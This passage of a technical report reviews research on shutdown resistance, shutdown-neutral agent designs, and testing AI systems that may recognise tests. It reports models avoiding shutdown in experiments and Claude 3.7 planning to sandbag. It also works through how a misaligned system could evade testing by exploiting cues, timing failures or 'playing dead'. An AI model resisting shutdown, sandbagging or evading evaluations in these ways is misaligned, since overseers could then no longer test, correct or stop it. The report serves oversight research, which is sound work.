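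The first of these reasons depends on what the agent already believes, as in the off-switch game. Suppose a person who errs 5 per cent of the time asks the machine to stop. If the machine thought the action was good with probability 0.8, the request lowers this to about 0.17, and the machine stops. If it started at 0.98, the probability falls only to about 0.72. The action still has an expected value of 1.6, so the machine continues. A more emphatic warning would be stronger evidence, as Thorstad notes, but a sufficiently overconfident machine could still ignore it.

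Thorstad also examines experimental evidence from Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A prompt telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

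In another study, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated shutdown resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that we should hesitate to treat Schlatter and colleagues' findings as strong evidence that models resist when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. He also notes that the task involved no significant harm. His caution seems right, but the experiments don't show what a model would do if it understood the request and had a strong reason of its own to continue.

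He objects to what an agent must give up to satisfy POST. He compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. The dodger forgets that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best at each possible run length and ignores that it could make the run longer.

Suppose a gridworld has one coin within reach in a short run and nine in a long run. An ordinary agent presses the button that extends the run and collects nine coins. A DReST agent that chooses each length half the time collects five on average. Both have a usefulness score of 1, because the score compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the same run length. Thorstad points out that the gap in coins can grow without limit, and that Cullen and colleagues recognise their score differs from usefulness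 in the ordinary sense.

Thornley answers the dominance objection in a footnote on a similar example, in which someone asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and keep your windscreen than save the money and lose the windscreen. A POST agent has no such preference between a longer and a shorter run, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences.

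This argument defends the agent's rationality, but the user may still care how long the agent runs. An agent that manages her accounts wouldn't spend $1 to renew the licence for the software it runs on, even if another month of its work would earn her $100. This is because, for any given length of run, paying would leave her $1 poorer. She can avoid losing that income by renewing the licence herself.

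The random choices in the gridworlds may matter less in practice, since Thornley expects capable agents to face options that differ only in how likely each run length is. He also derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. In his example, one option earns the user $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, while the other earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. The agent adds each option's total earnings from a one-step run to those from a two-step run, gets $2 for the first option and $3 for the second, and chooses the second. This suits the user if the run will probably last two steps. But the agent would make the same choice if the run had a 99 per cent chance of stopping after one step, and the user would then earn 3 cents on average instead of the $1 from the first option.

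POST therefore handicaps an agent most when the agent has to keep itself running, or know when it will stop, to do its work. If people can handle both for the agent, the handicap may be small.

### When safe behaviour carries over to a new setting

An agent that shuts down reliably in one setting may not do so in another. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves two results about how far such behaviour carries over. Both use a measure of distance between settings rather than between agents. A setting consists of the states an agent can be in, its actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. Some states, such as being shut down, count as safe, and the agent can't leave them.

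The first result covers any agent whose choices are nearly optimal for a known reward. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches a safe state within N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best possible value reaches a safe state within N + 1 steps on average, provided no other state too closely resembles a safe one. For example, if ε is 0.1 and N is 10, every policy within 0.05 of the best in the new setting shuts down within 11 steps on average.

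To compare settings, they use a bisimulation distance. For a state s₁ in the first setting and s₂ in the second, it is

d(s₁, s₂) = max_a { c_R × |R₁(s₁, a) − R₂(s₂, a)| + c_T × W(P₁(s₁, a), P₂(s₂, a)) },

where R is the reward for action a, P gives the probabilities of the next state, and c_R and c_T are weights that add up to 1. W measures how far apart the two sets of next states are, using the same distance d. Two states are therefore close if every action brings similar rewards and leads to states that are themselves close. The distance between two settings is the largest gap between any state in one and its nearest match in the other.

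This result allows for small departures from rationality, but its premise is hard to satisfy. If resisting shutdown leaves an agent only 0.01 worse off, a policy of resisting forever is within 0.1 of the best, so the premise fails in the original setting. The theorem can extend an overseer's existing margin to similar settings, but it can't provide the initial margin.

The guarantee also fails if the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that looks almost like shutdown but can be escaped. If the agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping at each step, it will appear off for 1,000 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change to a setting can add such a state, after which nearly optimal agents never truly shut down. The theorem rules this out by requiring a minimum distance between safe states and all others.

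The second result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights no longer change. The states are now the model's internal representations of its inputs. The distance between settings combines how far these representations move, how sharply the model's outputs respond to such movements, and how much the transition probabilities change. For small enough changes, the fall in the probability of eventually shutting down, per unit of distance, is less than

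(1 / (1 − λ₁)) × (1 + 1 / (1 − λ₁)) × (number of safe states).

Here λ₁ (unrelated to the precision λ) measures how slowly the agent reaches a safe state. In the simplest case, with one running state and one safe state, λ₁ is the chance that the agent keeps running at each step.

| Chance of continuing at each step | Bound per unit of distance | Largest distance that guarantees a fall of less than 1 percentage point |
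|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 0.00009 |
| 99% | 10,100 | 0.000001 |

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to be practical. The second result also does not cover a model that has been trained further, because the training would have changed the model's policy.

The definition of safety is also weak, because an agent counts as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists for a while. A setting that gave every agent a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at each step would meet the definition, even though agents would take a million steps on average to stop.

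The guarantee may also be weaker for more capable models, because a model that can tell a test from real use will represent the two differently, which increases the distance between the settings. Gunter and colleagues point out that developers can at least measure this distance directly and so notice when it grows.

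## Testing a system that may recognise the test

To use almost any of the schemes above, an overseer first has to run tests. She might count how often an honest debater slips, measure how large a loss a system tolerates, or see whether an agent will pay to avoid shutdown. She then assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the tests. If its errors are random, this is ordinary sampling, like opening a few tins from a batch. If the system reasons about which tasks are tests, the tests can instead deter it, as speed cameras deter drivers who don't know which ones are switched on. Sampling and deterrence need different numbers of tests and support different conclusions. (Calculations in this section are original to this report unless they come from a named source.)

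### Counting failures

Suppose a system fails on a fixed share p of tasks, and each failure is independent of the others. Its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests, so 300 clean tests show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 1 per cent. For n clean tests, the bound is roughly 3/n.

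A bound of 1 per cent still allows 100 failures in 10,000 uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests must also be independent. If the overseer runs 30 tasks ten times each, and each task either always or never triggers the fault, she has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

Evaluators can use this method without assuming anything about the system's aims, but the tests must resemble the tasks the system will face in use.

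### A system that chooses when to fail

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the conclusion drawn from testing depends on the kind of system. In its example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never produces insecure code. Once released, the assistant will write code 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that its goal is to put security flaws into real code.

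| If misaligned, the assistant | Chance that it passes | Flaws in 10,000 uses if it passes | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at random on 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Plans ahead but can't tell tests from use | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Plans ahead and can always tell | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

The assistant in the second row has to choose a single failure rate for both tests and real use. A higher rate means more flaws if the company releases it but a lower chance of release, and the best compromise is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37 per cent chance of passing. If the assistant mistakenly chose half this rate, it would lose only 18 per cent of its expected payoff, but its chance of passing would rise to 61 per cent. If it chose double the rate, it would lose only 27 per cent, but its chance of passing would fall to 14 per cent. The company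 therefore can't rely on the 37 per cent figure if the assistant is only nearly rational.

The second row also assumes that the assistant gains nothing from writing good code in use. If it gains even a thousandth as much from good code as from a flaw, then under Kovařík and colleagues' formula its best strategy is essentially never to insert a flaw. It would then pass every test, and the company would learn nothing about its aims, but its code in use would also be sound.

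### Hiding which tasks are real

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies this kind of testing in general. The overseer can decline to use a system but can't punish it. A misaligned system gains R if it misbehaves in the real task, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if she never uses it. If it knows which tasks are tests, it behaves well in all of them and then misbehaves in the real task, so she learns nothing from the tests.

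The overseer therefore simulates the real task N times, makes the simulations look exactly like it, and prevents the system from remembering earlier rounds. She also commits in advance to a rule for using the system. Because every round looks the same, the system must behave well with the same probability γ in each. If she uses it only after N good results, its expected payoff is

γ^N × (R − (R + 1)γ).

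The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is what it expects from the real task. The payoff is highest when

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

If R is 9, the system behaves well 45 per cent of the time when there is one test. With ten tests, it behaves well 82 per cent of the time and passes all ten 13 per cent of the time. With 50 tests, those figures are 88 per cent and 0.2 per cent. The rate of good behaviour never exceeds 90 per cent, because above that the real task would be worth less than nothing to the system. Enough tests will therefore screen out almost every misaligned system.

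The overseer can also use tests to make a misaligned system behave well more often. Suppose she runs many tests and accepts any system that behaves well in slightly under 90 per cent of them. A misaligned system's best response is to behave well just often enough to pass, and it must then do the same in the real task. If good behaviour is worth 1 to her and bad behaviour −1, such a system is worth about 0.8 to her on average. If half of all systems are misaligned, she gets 0.9 on average this way and 0.5 by screening.

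Disciplining works only if the overseer can commit to her rule. Once she expects a misaligned system to be worth 0.8, she would rather use it whatever the tests show, and a system that foresees this has no reason to behave well. Screening doesn't depend on commitment in this way. Chen and colleagues also consider a system that remembers earlier rounds but doesn't know how many tests there will be. In that case, tests can both screen and discipline if the overseer can commit, but they are useless to her if she can't.

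This requires a lot of reasoning from the system. It has to know or work out the rule and the number of tests, estimate the chance that the current task is real, and choose the probability that serves it best over the whole series. If an agent has no memory, the plan that looked best at the start may no longer look best when the agent has to decide, depending on how it estimates its place in the series. Chen and colleagues assume that the system avoids this inconsistency.

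They also assume that an aligned system never slips. If it slipped in 1 per cent of tasks, an overseer who demanded 50 good results in a row would reject it about 40 per cent of the time.

The method suits only tasks that the overseer can simulate convincingly and whose results the overseer can judge. Chen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of work that is easy to check, but doubt that the same is true of valuable tasks that involve long-term planning.

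### How many tests deter

An overseer can often penalise a system that fails a test, for example by lowering its reward, as well as decline to use it. Suppose the system gains 100 by misbehaving in a real task and loses 5 by misbehaving in a test, and it can't tell the two apart. With t tests for every real task, misbehaving everywhere gains it 100 and loses it 5t, so it breaks even at t = 20. If there are more tests than that, its best response is to behave well.

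Now suppose that some cue, such as a customer's name in the files, appears in 90 per cent of real tasks and 20 per cent of tests. A system that misbehaves whenever it sees the cue gains 0.9 × 100 = 90 per real task and loses 0.2 × 5 × t = t in tests. The overseer now needs 90 tests per real task to reach the break-even point. When the cue is absent, three tests are enough. The number needed for any cue is

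t = (gain ÷ penalty) × (share of real tasks with the cue ÷ share of tests with the cue).

Running ninety tests for every real task would take a lot of resources, but the overseer can reduce that number by changing the other terms. If she limits the system's permissions so that misbehaving gains only 10, nine tests are enough. If she instead puts the cue into 80 per cent of tests, she needs 22.5. *AutoHoney* describes an automated way to make tests more realistic by placing opportunities for misconduct in real production code instead of artificial settings.

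Chen and colleagues prove that, even with noisy cues, enough tests will screen out almost every misaligned system, as long as every cue also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. But noisy cues may make many more tests necessary. In their model with R = 9, the cue from this example would raise a misaligned system's chance of passing 100 tests from about 1 in 100,000 to 4 per cent.

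A cue that never appears in tests is much worse, because a system that sees it can be certain the task is real. If more than 10 per cent of real tasks in the same model contain such a cue, then once the number of tests passes a certain point, the system's best strategy is to behave perfectly until it sees the cue, and further tests can't catch it.

### When the system misjudges the odds

The overseer might run 180 tests per real task, twice the break-even number, to leave a margin. A system that sees the cue should then estimate a 2.4 per cent chance that the task is real, and it would lose 2.4 on average by misbehaving.

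Suppose the system wrongly believes that the cue appears in only 5 per cent of tests. It will misbehave every time it sees the cue, so deterrence fails. But 36 of the 180 tests contain the cue, so the overseer will soon see it misbehave. A system that believes every task is a test makes the opposite mistake. It behaves well on every task until something convinces it that its work is real.

The overseer's own mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose a cue she hasn't noticed appears in half of real tasks and in one test in 10,000. The system gains 50 per real task by acting on this cue and loses 0.09. There is a 98 per cent chance that none of the 180 tests contains the cue, so she will probably see a perfect record.

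Noise in the system's choices also weakens deterrence. A logit system with λ = 1 would misbehave in about 8 per cent of the tasks that contain the first cue. She could not bring this below 0.7 per cent without raising the penalty, because the system would lose at most 5 on average by misbehaving, however many tests she ran. She can at least count these errors, because they appear in tests.

If a system fails at a fixed rate without weighing anything, penalties have no effect, but sampling works as usual. Neither penalties nor sampling are reliable if a system has simply learned to act differently when a cue is present. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to eliminate fast replication by checking for it in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast except in those episodes. They did not weigh gains against penalties,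 so a larger penalty would not have deterred them, and their behaviour in the tests did not resemble their behaviour elsewhere.

### How hard it is to find the best strategy

Even a system that weighs the odds may not find its best strategy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that forget what they have seen or done. Finding the best strategy for such an agent is NP-hard in general, and even approximating the best payoff can be hard. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer no longer worked on testing problems whose decision trees had more than about 100,000 nodes.

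Simpler methods, which improve a strategy in small steps until no small change helps, did much better. In the paper's main results, they found the best strategy in every case where the solver had established what it was. One of them took about seven minutes on a testing problem with 4 million nodes. But Tewolde and colleagues construct a problem in which these methods stop at a strategy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

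Their simplest testing example shows how an agent could get stuck. The agent gains 10 by misbehaving in real use and 1 by behaving well. The overseer can run up to two tests. Each time, she tests the agent with probability 4/5 and otherwise puts it to use at once. Misbehaving in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0. The agent does best by behaving well about 55 per cent of the time, which earns it 2.43 on average, compared with 2 if it always misbehaves. But if an agent that always misbehaves starts to behave well occasionally, its average payoff at first falls slightly, so an agent that learns in small steps might never make the change.

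An overseer therefore shouldn't treat the calculated optimum as a forecast. She also shouldn't be reassured by the hardness result, since realistic testing problems may be among the easy ones. A real system would, however, have the added difficulty of estimating the probabilities and payoffs, all of which Tewolde and colleagues' agents know.

The model also allows tests in several areas of work. A system may behave well in one area, such as writing essays, because a failure there would remove its chance to misbehave in another, such as programming. Good results in one area can therefore depend on what the system aims to do in others.

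### How well models recognise tests

The number of tests needed depends on how well a system can tell tests from use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. Each model read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and answered up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test. A transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to a test.

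Their main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three proprietary families, with OpenAI's models, for example, rising from 0.78 to 0.83. Li and colleagues build on an earlier study by Needham and colleagues, which found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents at work.

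Some of this may reflect the choice of transcripts. About three quarters of the tests were chats, compared with 56 per cent of the real transcripts. A judge that called every chat a test and everything else real would have an AUROC of 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that 11 per cent of the variation in scores came from which model had produced the real transcript, and they partly corrected for this. Using the same questions for every model could lower the AUROC by up to 0.08.

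The AUROC is an average, but a system that plans ahead will act on the strongest cues. The table converts the lowest and highest results into tests per real task, using the same gain of 100 and penalty of 5 as before. This conversion assumes that the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width.

| How real a task must look before the system misbehaves | AUROC 0.76 | AUROC 0.89 |
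|---|---|---|
| As real as the most realistic 20% of tests | About 56 tests | About 81 tests |
| As real as the most realistic 1% of tests | About 180 tests | About 550 tests |

So the overseer needs to know how many tests look thoroughly real, and a single figure for evaluation awareness doesn't tell her.

These results show what models can recognise when asked, but not how often they consider the question during ordinary work or what they do about it. Li and colleagues cite some evidence on this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

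Such rates are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Models that don't reason before answering mention being tested less than 1 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues cite other studies in which researchers strengthened or removed the internal signals linked to this awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Recognising a test therefore affects how at least those models behave, so an overseer can't assume that a model that recognises a test will behave as if it hadn't.

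### Failing on purpose

A system may have a reason to do badly on a test of ability. Doing so deliberately is known as sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce part of Claude 3.7's reasoning in a test whose documents stated that a high score in biology would prevent the model's release. The model first planned to give some wrong answers to stay below 50 per cent. It then decided that the test was probably about its honesty, and answered correctly. Recognising the test improved its conduct here, so the result doesn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the test.

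If a system tries its best and scores 40 per cent, its ability is around 40 per cent. If it may be holding back, the score shows only that it can do at least that well. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on the same asymmetry, that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a low score is of inability, unless the system cheated.

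More questions will reduce sampling error but won't show how much a system is holding back. But on 100 questions with four possible answers each, a system that guessed would score 15 or less only about 1 per cent of the time. A score below 15 therefore suggests that the system being tested knew many of the answers and avoided them.

Whether an overseer can screen out such systems depends on how ability relates to aims across systems. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, she can do as well as if she knew both, provided that more capable systems are less biased. If more capable systems are more biased, asking systems to show their ability achieves nothing, and she does best to give them all the same permissions.

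### One programme for both kinds of system

An overseer who doesn't know whether her system errs at random or plans ahead can design one set of tests for both. She draws the tests at random from records of real tasks, which makes the sample representative, and blocks their real-world effects. She gives the system no memory of earlier tests and continues testing while it is in use. She announces the penalty and the ratio of tests to real tasks, and keeps to them, to deter a system that plans ahead.

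She should also count separately the tests that contain each cue she knows about. Suppose the system will do ten high-stakes tasks, and she runs 180 tests for each. Of the 1,800 tests, 360 contain the cue from the earlier example. If the system never fails, the result supports a different conclusion under each assumption:

| Assumption about the system | What 1,800 clean tests establish |
|---|---|
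| It fails at random | It fails on less than 0.17% of tasks |
| It fails at random, but only when the cue is present | It fails on less than 0.83% of tasks with the cue |
| It weighs the odds correctly and has no better cue | Good conduct is its best response in use, whatever its aims |
| It has a reliable cue that she doesn't know about | Almost nothing about its conduct in use |

The percentages hold with 95 per cent confidence. In the third row, the system behaves well because of the penalty and the ratio of tests, and its clean record only confirms that it responded to them. An aligned system would have produced the same record, so tests reveal less about a system's aims when penalties deter more reliably.

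As with repeated debates, a single failure shouldn't lead to automatic rejection, because an honest system that slips once in 1,000 tasks would have an 83 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 1,800 tests. She should first check whether the failure was a slip or a choice, as with the coding agent that deleted a test.

All these conclusions depend on her noticing failures. If she notices only half of them, she needs twice as many tests both to reach the same sampling bound and to deter the system. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a system has no reason, in tests or in use, to avoid harm that she never detects.

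More tests won't help much if the system recognises them by a cue she doesn't know about, but reviewing real work can, because there is no test to recognise. If she reviews one real task in ten, always recognises misconduct there, and imposes a penalty of more than 1,000, the expected penalty exceeds the gain of 100. Her review comes after any harm has happened, so she should still require approval before any irreversible action.
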